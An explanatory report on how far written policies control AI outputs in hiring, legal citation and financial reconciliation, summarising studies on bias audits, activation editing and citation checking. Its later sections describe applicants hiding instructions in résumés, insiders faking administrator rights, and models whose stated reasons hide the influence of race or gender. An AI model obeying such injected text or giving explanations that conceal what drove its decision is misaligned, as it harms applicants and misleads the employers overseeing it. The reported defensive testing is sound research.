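# Enforcing written policies on AI outputs in hiring, legal drafting and financial reconciliation

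## What a machine can and cannot check in hiring, legal drafting and reconciliation

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a request. Organisations use these models to screen job applicants, draft legal documents and carry out reconciliation, which means matching a company's own records with an outside record, such as a bank statement, and explaining every difference. The organisation that deploys a model (its deployer) usually gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, before any user's request arrives. For example, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used a system prompt that cast the model as a hiring manager and allowed it to answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen.

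In this report, a policy is a rule in ordinary language about what an AI output, or the person using it, must or must not do. Staff handbooks, professional codes and statutes contain policies, and a deployer can also put one into the system prompt. An organisation relies on a written policy alone when it gives the policy to a model or to its staff with no separate check, record or penalty. The risk depends a good deal on how easily anyone could discover a breach. In some fields a program can discover breaches by automatic verification, which means checking whether an output obeys a rule without using judgement.

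### Code as the contrast

Automatic verification works best in software. A programmer writes a test, a short program that runs the new code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The test passes or fails without anyone having to judge the result. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls fields like this verifiable domains and contrasts them with semi-verifiable ones, where somebody must exercise judgement.

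Even in software, a test covers only what its author thought to test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts, in which a function that fits a curve to paired values x and y mishandled missing values. The test for the repair included pairs with both values missing but none with only one missing, so an AI system's incorrect repair passed. Such gaps are fairly common. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark on which AI systems repair real faults in open-source software, and ran them on repairs that had passed the original tests. It found that 170 of 599 repairs (28.4%) were wrong in one version of the benchmark and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in another. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct repair.

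Some policies outside software also translate into code. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) treat a policy as a set of rules, each of which is satisfied, violated or unknown at any point in a model's work. A rule is unknown when the work so far does not contain enough information to decide. One of their examples is a shop's rule that credit for a cancelled order must go back to the original source of payment. Code can check this by comparing two fields, the refund's destination and the payment's source. No such comparison exists for "prioritize customer satisfaction", their example of an informal guideline. They also concede that it is hard to be sure a set of checks catches every violation, especially when a policy leaves some rules implicit.

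### Three sample rules

Most rules in hiring, law and accounting fall between the refund rule and the customer-satisfaction rule. The table divides one realistic rule from each field into the parts a machine can check and the parts it cannot.

| Sample rule | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not let sex or race affect the shortlist" | Absence of names and other listed fields from the model's input; selection rates for each group; any change in the decision when only the name changes | Which other features stand in for sex or race; whether a requirement that disadvantages one group is necessary for the job |
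| "Cite only authorities that support the proposition" | Existence of the case; accuracy of the reference; presence of the quoted words in the source | Whether the passage supports the claim, and whether it applies to the facts at hand |
| "Explain every unmatched item" | Arithmetic; a list of unmatched items whose total equals the difference; an explanation, a date and a reviewer's name for each | Whether the explanation is true, and whether the document behind it is the right one |

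The right-hand column is hard for a different reason in each row.

### Hiring: a breach may show only across many decisions

A rejected application rarely shows why the employer rejected it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) describes the difficulty as determining what the outcome would have been if the same person had been of another race. Let Y<sub>b</sub> be a black applicant's actual outcome and Y<sub>w</sub> the outcome the same applicant would have had if white. The effect of discrimination on that applicant is the difference between the two, but only Y<sub>b</sub> occurs. Researchers therefore compare group averages instead.

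Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the software shortlists 75 men and 50 women. The selection rates are 15% and 10%, a ratio of 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American guideline, a ratio below 0.8 points to adverse impact. But none of the 450 rejected women can tell from the ratio whether her own rejection was unfair. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses this limitation of group measures as the starting point for another method.

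That method exploits an advantage software has over a human recruiter, which is that an auditor can run it again. In a paired test, the auditor gives a system two inputs that differ in one feature only and compares the decisions. Barach's version changes a whole group of features together. If s(x) is the score of applicant x, and x′ is the same applicant with every listed feature that reveals or stands in for sex, race or age set to the value of the advantaged group, then the shift is

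Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′).

A negative shift means that those features lowered the score. If the decision changes between x and x′, those features determined the outcome. Software therefore makes the missing half of the National Research Council's comparison observable for each applicant.

The test covers only the features that the auditor lists. A postcode, a career break or the name of a women's college can carry information about race or sex, and the test misses any such feature left off the list. A free-text résumé adds more of these features. Barach tried the method on census income data and criminal-risk data, neither of which contains hiring records. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not bring it to the legal threshold, because features that counted as merit were correlated with group membership.

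The sample rule is also ambiguous in a way that no program can resolve. As the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains, American employment law has two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Under disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral but falls more harshly on one group can be unlawful even without intent, unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. (Federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate impact, but the statute still provides for it.) Changing the name on a résumé mainly tests for disparate treatment, while comparing selection rates most directly tests for disparate impact. A program can run both checks, and a system can pass one and fail the other. Somebody still has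 to decide which kind of discrimination the rule was about, and whether five years' unbroken experience is necessary for the job.

### Law: somebody has to read the source

In legal drafting, a single citation can breach the policy. The sources needed to check it are usually public, but reading them correctly is hard. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, separates failures of existence, where there is no such source, from failures of fidelity, where the drafter misreports a real source, and failures of applicability, where the source does not govern the question.

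A program can usually check whether a cited legal authority exists. A fabricated authority is a case, quotation or holding that an AI system invented and presented as real law, and a database lookup will expose most invented cases. One report in *LegalCiteTrust* relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation", which sounds like a real regulation, but the checking software could not match it to any valid legal document.

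Quotations are nearly as easy to check, but the check must allow for omitted text. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset on Canadian law, found that a model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant sub-paragraph and left out the text in between. Lawyers may legitimately quote this way, but a search for the whole string would classify the quotation as invented. *GRACE* therefore graded each match, from identical text, through differences in spacing and punctuation, to separate fragments that all occur word for word in the act. It discarded questions whose citations matched only in part or not at all.

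None of this shows whether the cited passage supports the proposition. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered them, either substituting another case or changing only the page number. Fourteen model configurations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93 to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it dealt with the same topic.

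Models that caught more errors also tended to raise more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages and objected to 34.9% of the sound citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and objected to 4.1%. Verma does not claim that altered page numbers represent the mistakes made in real drafting, and newer models may well do better. Still, whether a citation is sound is sometimes a matter of judgment. Three legal analysts labelled ten citations from each collection and agreed unanimously on nine from the opinions and eight from the briefs. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the lawyer who files must verify that an authority supports the claim.

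### Accounts: the totals can agree and the entries be wrong

Bookkeeping looks like the easiest of the three fields to automate, because much of it is arithmetic. Each transaction becomes a journal entry with equal debits and credits, and a program can confirm that they balance. Much of a reconciliation policy is equally mechanical. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Treasury Financial Manual Guidance*, which covers US government agencies' accounts with the Treasury, requires staff to list every unmatched item, confirm that the list adds up to the reported difference, research why each one is unmatched and clear it within two months. The University System of Georgia's *1.9 Reconciliations* gives its institutions thirty days from receipt of a bank statement to reconcile it, and for some other reconciliations it requires documents showing who prepared the work, who reviewed it and when. A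 program can check the list, the total, the deadline and whether a reviewer is named, but it can't tell from the name whether that person reviewed the work.

Matching totals are weak evidence that the entries behind them are correct. Suppose a company's ledger shows $10,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows $9,700. A clerk or a model can post $300 of "bank charges", after which the two records agree and every arithmetic check passes, though the $300 may have been a duplicate payment or a theft. Two errors of equal size can also cancel each other out. Official guidance therefore sends the checker back to the documents. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service tells agencies not to make unsupported entries, and the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Bank Reconciliations* directs local governments to find which transaction caused a remaining difference and what it represents.

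Language models are weak at citing the documents that support a journal entry. In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses and asked for journal entries that cited their supporting documents. On a subset of the records, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents, and more insistent instructions about citing lowered that share by only 1.4 percentage points. Replaying such entries through a ledger can still produce a correct balance sheet. The researchers could detect the wrong citations automatically because they had generated the businesses and held the answer key. A real company has no answer key, so a person has to check the citations against the documents.

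### What an organisation can add to the text

An enforcement mechanism is anything beyond the text of a policy that makes a breach less likely, detects it or attaches a cost to it. Mechanisms differ in whether they act on the model, on its output or on the person responsible:

- Instructions act on the model. Strictly they are the policy itself, placed in the system prompt, and with nothing else attached they remain a written policy alone.
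- Training acts on the model when a developer adjusts it towards outputs that obey the policy, and on the person when an employer teaches staff the rule.
- An AI judge acts on the output. It is a language model that a deployer asks to decide whether another output obeys a policy, often with the help of a rubric, a list of separate criteria, sometimes with weights, for scoring the output.
- Human review also acts on the output: a person examines it, with the power to change it, before it takes effect.
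- Sampling acts on a portion of the outputs, usually afterwards, as when an auditor redoes some of the year's reconciliations.
- Records act on the person, because a log of who checked what, and when, lets others discover neglect later.
- Penalties act on the person too, through discipline, fines or lost pay.

AI judges are the obvious candidate for the right-hand column of the table because they can read a source or an invoice. But they exercise judgement and can be wrong, so their verdicts do not amount to automatic verification. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists known weaknesses, including sensitivity to the order of material, different verdicts on repeated runs, and a tendency to run separate criteria together. A coded check seems to be the better choice where one is possible. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 tasks in desktop software.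 The coded checker, which read the application's exact state, agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, while the AI judge agreed on 95.

Where no coded check exists, the natural standard is how often experts agree with each other. Dücker and colleagues had pairs of investment bankers apply 2,464 rubric criteria to AI-produced financial work, and the two bankers agreed on 92.1% of them. The researchers' AI judge, running on Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.864 at finding the criteria the work failed, where 1 means it found every failure and raised no false alarms. A judge with that score is useful, but an organisation would want to know which failures it missed before letting it replace a reviewer.

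### Existence, observance and results

Whether a policy exists, whether anyone followed it, and whether outcomes improved are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) separates similar questions for prosecutors deciding how much credit a company under investigation deserves for its compliance programme. It directs them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and with adequate resources, and whether it works in practice. A programme that is poorly resourced and poorly applied may be what the guidance calls a "paper program". If the company uses AI, prosecutors should also ask how it monitors and enforces accountability for that use, and what baseline of human decision-making it uses to assess the AI.

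The policy document proves that a policy exists. Proof that staff or a model followed it has to come from records or from someone repeating the check. Showing that the policy changed outcomes is harder, because it requires a comparison with what happened before the policy or what happens without it. A law firm might have a signed citation check for every brief it files and still file as many unsupported citations as it did the year before. Or the number might fall because the firm bought a better model, not because of the policy.

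## Written instructions to models that screen job applicants

An employer that screens applicants with a language model can tell it in the system prompt not to discriminate. Two studies from 2023 suggested that this written policy alone might be enough. When researchers changed only the name or pronouns in an application, a short instruction against bias brought the difference between groups close to zero. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in a prompt more like an employer's own.

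### Fairness instructions in a realistic prompt

Karvonen and Marks used real résumés from information technology workers, about 110 to 120 in each test. They gave models the same résumé with names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and 4 Sonnet, and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four models whose parameters anyone can download (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B).

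Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

- a legal reminder, two sentences long, that discrimination is illegal;
- a two-way ban, which forbade discrimination against historically disadvantaged groups and also in their favour;
- an assumptions check, which told the model to look for hidden assumptions and for requirements the job did not really need;
- a fairness statement of several paragraphs, which warned that a language model might consistently favour one group despite good intentions.

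In the simple version of the test, the prompt gave no details about the employer. The gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates, averaged over the four instructions, was about two percentage points or less for every model. The realistic version named a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and described its culture using text from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Average gaps then rose to as much as 12 points. The table shows the results with Meta's text, as the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points.

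| Model | Legal reminder | Two-way ban | Assumptions check | Fairness statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |

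Every gap in the table favours Black candidates. The gaps between men and women were generally smaller and mostly favoured women. No wording was best for every model. The two-way ban did much better than the others on Mistral but worse than the plain legal reminder on Gemini. Each figure is based on a little over two hundred comparisons, so a difference of a few points between neighbouring cells may be chance. But an employer could hardly have predicted from the wording which of the four instructions would work best on its model.

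When the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average race gaps with Meta's text shrank to between roughly zero and four points. Adding the top-10% requirement raised them again to between about five and eight points. Karvonen and Marks also tested whether Meta's remarks about diversity, combined with the instruction, had pushed the models towards minority candidates. When they deleted those remarks, gaps of similar size remained.

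Their published results include no condition without an instruction, so they show that large gaps survived the instructions but not whether the gaps would have been larger or smaller without them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) did include that comparison, though with older models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study ran 120 résumés with and without a line requiring the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The line did not consistently reduce the differences between men and women in hiring, ratings or suggested pay. The study measured how confidently a difference can be detected, rather than how large it is, so its results are a poor guide to how much the line helped or hurt in any one case.

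### Explanations that left out the name

A manager who reads the model's reasons may not catch this kind of bias. Karvonen and Marks examined written explanations from conditions where the interview rates clearly differed, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. Neither method found any explanation that mentioned race or gender. They also studied Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its reasoning mentioned that influence.

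One of these résumés described about twenty years of technical work, mostly in the military. The model described this experience as transferable and recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but counted the same military background against the candidate and recommended rejection when the name was Todd Baker. A manager who saw only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

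Later work suggests that explanations are sometimes more informative. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. They tested seven models on the same collection of résumés and found gaps of about three to five points, again in favour of women and Black candidates. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. Several models mentioned gender or race more often than that, although saying gender was "not a factor" also counted as a mention. Reading the explanations would therefore expose some of these effects and miss others.

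### Editing the model

An instruction to disregard race leaves the model's internal representation of race intact. Karvonen and Marks tried altering the representation. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. Earlier research had found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that activations for texts about men, say, tend to lie further along it than activations for texts about women. The edit finds such directions for race and gender and removes the differences along them:

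1. Run the model on short artificial scenarios that differ in the race or gender of the person described. At each layer, average the activations for each group. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its usual spread, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives u, the direction that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u). Here r·u measures how far r lies along u.
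4. While the model screens résumés, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u. Do this at every layer and every token, with one such correction for race and one for gender.

Because u has length 1, the new activation satisfies v′·u = v·u − (v·u − b) = b. If the White average lies at 3 along the race direction and the Black average at 1, the correction moves every activation to 2 along that direction, whatever name is on the résumé. It leaves the rest of the activation, which should carry information about skills and experience, unchanged. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

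With the instructions still in the prompt, the edit reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually to below one point. A few individual combinations had larger gaps, such as Gemma-3 12B under the assumptions check, which still selected women for interviews 5.4 points more often than men. Because the directions came from artificial scenarios and the test used real résumés, the edit is less likely to have merely been fitted to the test.

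The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, by less than half a point for Gemma-2 and Mistral but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. It could also change the overall interview rate. In the Meta test, Gemma-3 12B selected about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates for interviews before the edit, and about 67% of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts primarily to the correction of bias, but correcting bias alone would presumably have produced a rate between the two earlier ones. An employer would need to check the new rate before relying on the edited model. The employer would also need access to the model's parameters, so the researchers could edit only the four downloadable models.

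### Clues that remain without a name

Employers could instead remove names before the model sees the résumé, but other details can still suggest an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks tested this by adding a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. Despite the fairness instructions, the four downloadable models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges, by as much as 7.6 points on average. The internal edit reduced that gap too, though the scenarios used to build it included no such colleges.

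Less obvious details can have the same effect, and models do not always favour the same groups. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, without names, using languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities to suggest four ethnicities and two genders. The 18 models they tested could often infer both ethnicity and gender, and tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models to explain their choices may have made the disparities larger. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that demographic information could be recovered from the prose of 620 résumés even when languages were held constant, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757.

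In the same study, a model had to choose between two candidates in 41,717 comparisons. The format of the question and the order of the candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between groups, which looks like severe discrimination. An employer that responded by rewriting its fairness instruction would not have addressed the cause.

### What changed in newer models

Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2024 and 2025. By June 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had reported a much larger paired test of fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The applicants in a pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

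The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced White-named applicants 2.12 points more often than Black-named ones, somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two others also favoured Black names, but not significantly after a correction for testing many models, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women and two showed no gap.

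The arithmetic behind the 2.12 points shows what a paired test measures. In most pairs GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer. These pairs add equally to the two groups' success rates and cancel out. That leaves the pairs in which the answers differed: 953 in which only the White-named applicant advanced, and 443 in which only the Black-named applicant did. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points.

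To see whether chance could explain it, suppose that names typical of either group were equally likely to win. The 1,396 differing pairs should then split like coin tosses, with about 698 on each side and rarely more than 40 away from that. The actual count is 255 away. McNemar's test turns this comparison into a single number, where b and c are the two counts:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

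Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty. The four pairs for each advertisement are not fully independent, so the researchers also resampled whole advertisements, and the gap stayed between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

No single yes-or-no answer would have revealed any of this. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 91% of applicants, which means it rejected roughly 2,400 of the Black-named ones. In 953 of those cases, about two in five, it had accepted an otherwise identical White-named applicant. An employer would not see that comparison, and these rejections look exactly like the others. Even a pair with different answers is weak evidence about the model as a whole, since in nearly a third of such pairs the model accepted the Black-named applicant and rejected the White-named one.

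A small test would probably miss the bias too. With 200 pairs and the same underlying rates, an employer should expect about eight differences in favour of White names and four in favour of Black names. McNemar's statistic would then be (4 − 1)² / 12 = 0.75, which is consistent with chance.

The system prompt in this study did not mention bias, so the results describe the models' default behavior and cannot show whether a fairness instruction would have helped. They do show that the bias such an instruction is meant to correct can vanish or reverse when an employer changes models. An employer that added a fairness instruction in 2023 and replaced GPT-3.5-turbo a year later might have seen the gap disappear and credited the instruction. An instruction written to protect Black applicants from an older model's bias could also, if it worked at all, increase a newer model's preference for them.

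The small gaps in the newer models do not show that the problem Karvonen and Marks found has gone away. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in both studies. It favoured Black names by 0.4 points in the larger study, and by more than eight on average in Karvonen and Marks's when the prompt included Meta's text and a fairness instruction. The studies used different résumés, jobs and prompts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the company text. But a small gap with a bare prompt is weak evidence that the gap will be small with the longer prompt an employer actually uses.

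### Whether the model picks the better candidate

A model that treats all names alike can still choose the wrong candidate. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, using pairs of résumés in which one candidate was known to be better qualified. They made the pairs by taking a résumé that met a job's requirements and removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% to 59%. With three differences, Claude was right 99% of the time. Most models' errors were refusals to choose, which are less harmful than wrong choices if a person then looks at the pair.

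The models did worse with equally qualified candidates. The right answer was to prefer neither, but most models picked one in more than 10% of pairs when the résumés included signs of race or gender. When forced to choose, the models selected White men least often overall, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Accuracy was also about nine percentage points lower on average with anonymised real résumés than with constructed ones.

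Name swaps hold qualifications fixed, so they miss disparities that arise from differences in qualifications. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,800 résumés from American population statistics, so education and experience varied between groups roughly as they do in reality. They then split each score difference that ran through the résumé into a part due to education and experience and a part due to name and address. These parts can cancel: if a demand for long experience lowers a group's average score by two points and a preference for its names raises it by two, the groups' average scores look equal. A name swap would detect only the preference for names. Separating the parts matters because American law treats them quite differently.

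The form of the question can also determine whether a job requirement has any effect. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb constructed 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and tested four downloadable models on them: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They asked for judgments in six formats: a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

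Scores out of 100 responded best to changes in qualifications. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, Nemotron's average score fell in all 14 jobs, but it shortlisted the candidate less often in only two. MiniMax's score for one software engineer dropped from 72 to 59.5, yet it still shortlisted that candidate every time. An employer could ask for a score and have a program apply the cut-off, but it would have to set a separate cut-off for each model, because the score that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73. When comparing two candidates, all four models chose the stronger one more often if that candidate came second, and Nemotron and DeepSeek usually chose the weaker one if the stronger came first.

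Roy and colleagues also tested names and found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames from India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. With American names, only Nemotron showed significant differences between groups. Scores for individual names could still vary widely. GPT-OSS gave the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Such a difference could keep an applicant from getting an interview even when there is no measurable bias against any group.

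### Instructions about who may change the rules

The evidence so far suggests that a written instruction is a weak control on a screening model, but the second half of Roy and colleagues' study suggests otherwise. They tested whether a model would obey only the people entitled to change a hiring rule. For instance, a human resources administrator might have the right to waive a requirement, while an ordinary recruiter does not. Applicants do not have that right either, but they have begun to hide instructions to the model in their résumés.

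In the first test, insiders asked for a change they had no right to make. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied with about 65% of these requests. Adding a written statement of who could change what reduced this to about 6%. Compliance fell to about 1% when the researchers also added marking, which replaces the spaces in the user's text with a special symbol so that the model can tell which words came from the user.

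A model that refused everything would also score well on this test, so Roy and colleagues checked legitimate requests too. With both protections in place, three of the four models followed every request from an authorised user, and all four followed such requests far more often than unauthorised ones. GPT-OSS refused every unauthorised request, including those from users who falsely claimed to be administrators. The surrounding software supported the written rule by supplying an identifier for each user, outside the text the user had written. The prompt told the models to rely on that identifier, so they did not have to judge users' claims by themselves.

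The study reports that compliance with instructions hidden in résumés fell from about 96% to below 6% when protections were added. These were a written warning to treat the résumé as evidence and never as a source of instructions, usually combined with some way of marking the résumé's text. Results differed sharply between models. The warning alone stopped every observed attempt against GPT-OSS. MiniMax and DeepSeek improved greatly when the researchers combined the warning with marking. Nemotron continued to follow the hidden instructions even with both protections, so an employer using it could not assume that the reported improvement applied.

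Successful manipulation usually left evidence in the model's justification. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which a request or hidden instruction went against the model's original decision. The decision was reversed in 93 of them, and in all 93 the justification contained a new inconsistency, such as listing a missing qualification as met. A new inconsistency appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. A reviewer who compares the justification with the résumé could therefore catch many of these breaches. This check would not have worked for the military résumé, because both of Claude's explanations fitted the facts.

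The tests used artificial résumés and a set of attacks fixed in advance, whereas a determined applicant could keep trying new attacks. The study did not examine authorised users who abuse their position.

### Why the permission rules held better

No one appears to have tested a fairness instruction and a permission rule in the same system, so any explanation of the difference has to combine separate studies. The best-supported explanation is that a model given a piece of information cannot reliably answer as it would have without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this directly, though with yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and promotions rather than résumés. They gave 65 scenarios to GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the person's race and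 gender, and used each model's answers without those details as its baseline.

Telling the models not to discriminate, or to ignore race and gender, partly reduced the average preference for particular groups, but it moved individual answers further from those the models gave without knowing race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance in log-odds of a "yes" was 3.85 with no instruction and 4.85 with an instruction not to discriminate. Asking the model to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender raised the distance to 9.24. When the scenario was sent without those details to a fresh copy of the same model, and the first copy was shown the result, both models mostly adopted the blinded answer and the significant group preferences disappeared.

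Karvonen and Marks's edit fits this explanation. The same models that showed large gaps under written instructions showed small ones once the researchers had neutralised the representations of race and gender. A permission rule requires a model to read a label and act on it, rather than forget something. It is plausible, but untested, that this is closer to what developers train models to do. Roy and colleagues found that compliance with unauthorised requests fell from about 6% to 1% when they added marking to make labels clearer, but they did not compare permission rules with fairness rules.

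Other differences between the studies could explain part of the contrast. Roy and colleagues used newer models and did not add the company descriptions and selectivity demands that had undone the fairness instructions. Those additions might weaken permission rules too. One study measured the gap between two groups' interview rates and the other measured the share of forbidden requests that succeeded, so a nine-point gap and a 1% failure rate are not directly comparable. Even a 1% failure rate could matter, because an applicant can submit many résumés in search of one that gets through.

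An employer can enforce the permission rule through its software instead of relying on the model. The software already records who is logged in and can block an unauthorised waiver before the request reaches the model. Roy and colleagues likewise have the software enforce permissions and treat the prompt as a way of communicating them. The closest equivalent for a fairness rule is to delete names and other listed details, but the model still receives an applicant's college, hobbies and way of writing.

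## Required bias audits and human review of hiring tools

An employer can tell whether a fairness instruction works only by measuring the decisions its screening tool makes. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires many employers to commission a bias audit of their tools every year and publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial hiring software. A more common safeguard is human review of a tool's recommendations.

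### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules give "substantially" a narrow meaning. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Early screening counts as well as the final choice. Searching a résumé bank for people who have not applied does not, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.)

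An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice in the employment section of its website is enough. Applicants can ask for an alternative process, but *Null Compliance* points out that the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

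A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool all year could owe about $547,500.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the group the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

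Suppose a tool advances 40% of the men who apply and 28% of the women. The women's impact ratio is 28 / 40 = 0.70. The auditor has to calculate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by each combination of the two.

The women's 0.70 is below the 0.8 line of the four-fifths rule, but that rule is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of the line does not settle whether there was unlawful discrimination. Local Law 144 does not use the rule or set any other passing mark, and DCWP tells employers that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit shows. An employer could publish the 0.70, keep using the tool and comply with Local Law 144. It would still have to obey the ordinary laws against discrimination, and the published ratio would give rejected women some evidence for a lawsuit.

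Ratios for small groups are unreliable. The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants, in which no sex or racial group has a ratio below 0.84. When the example combines sex and race, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules allow an auditor to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. Leaving these groups out avoids misleading figures, but it also denies them the audit's protection. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

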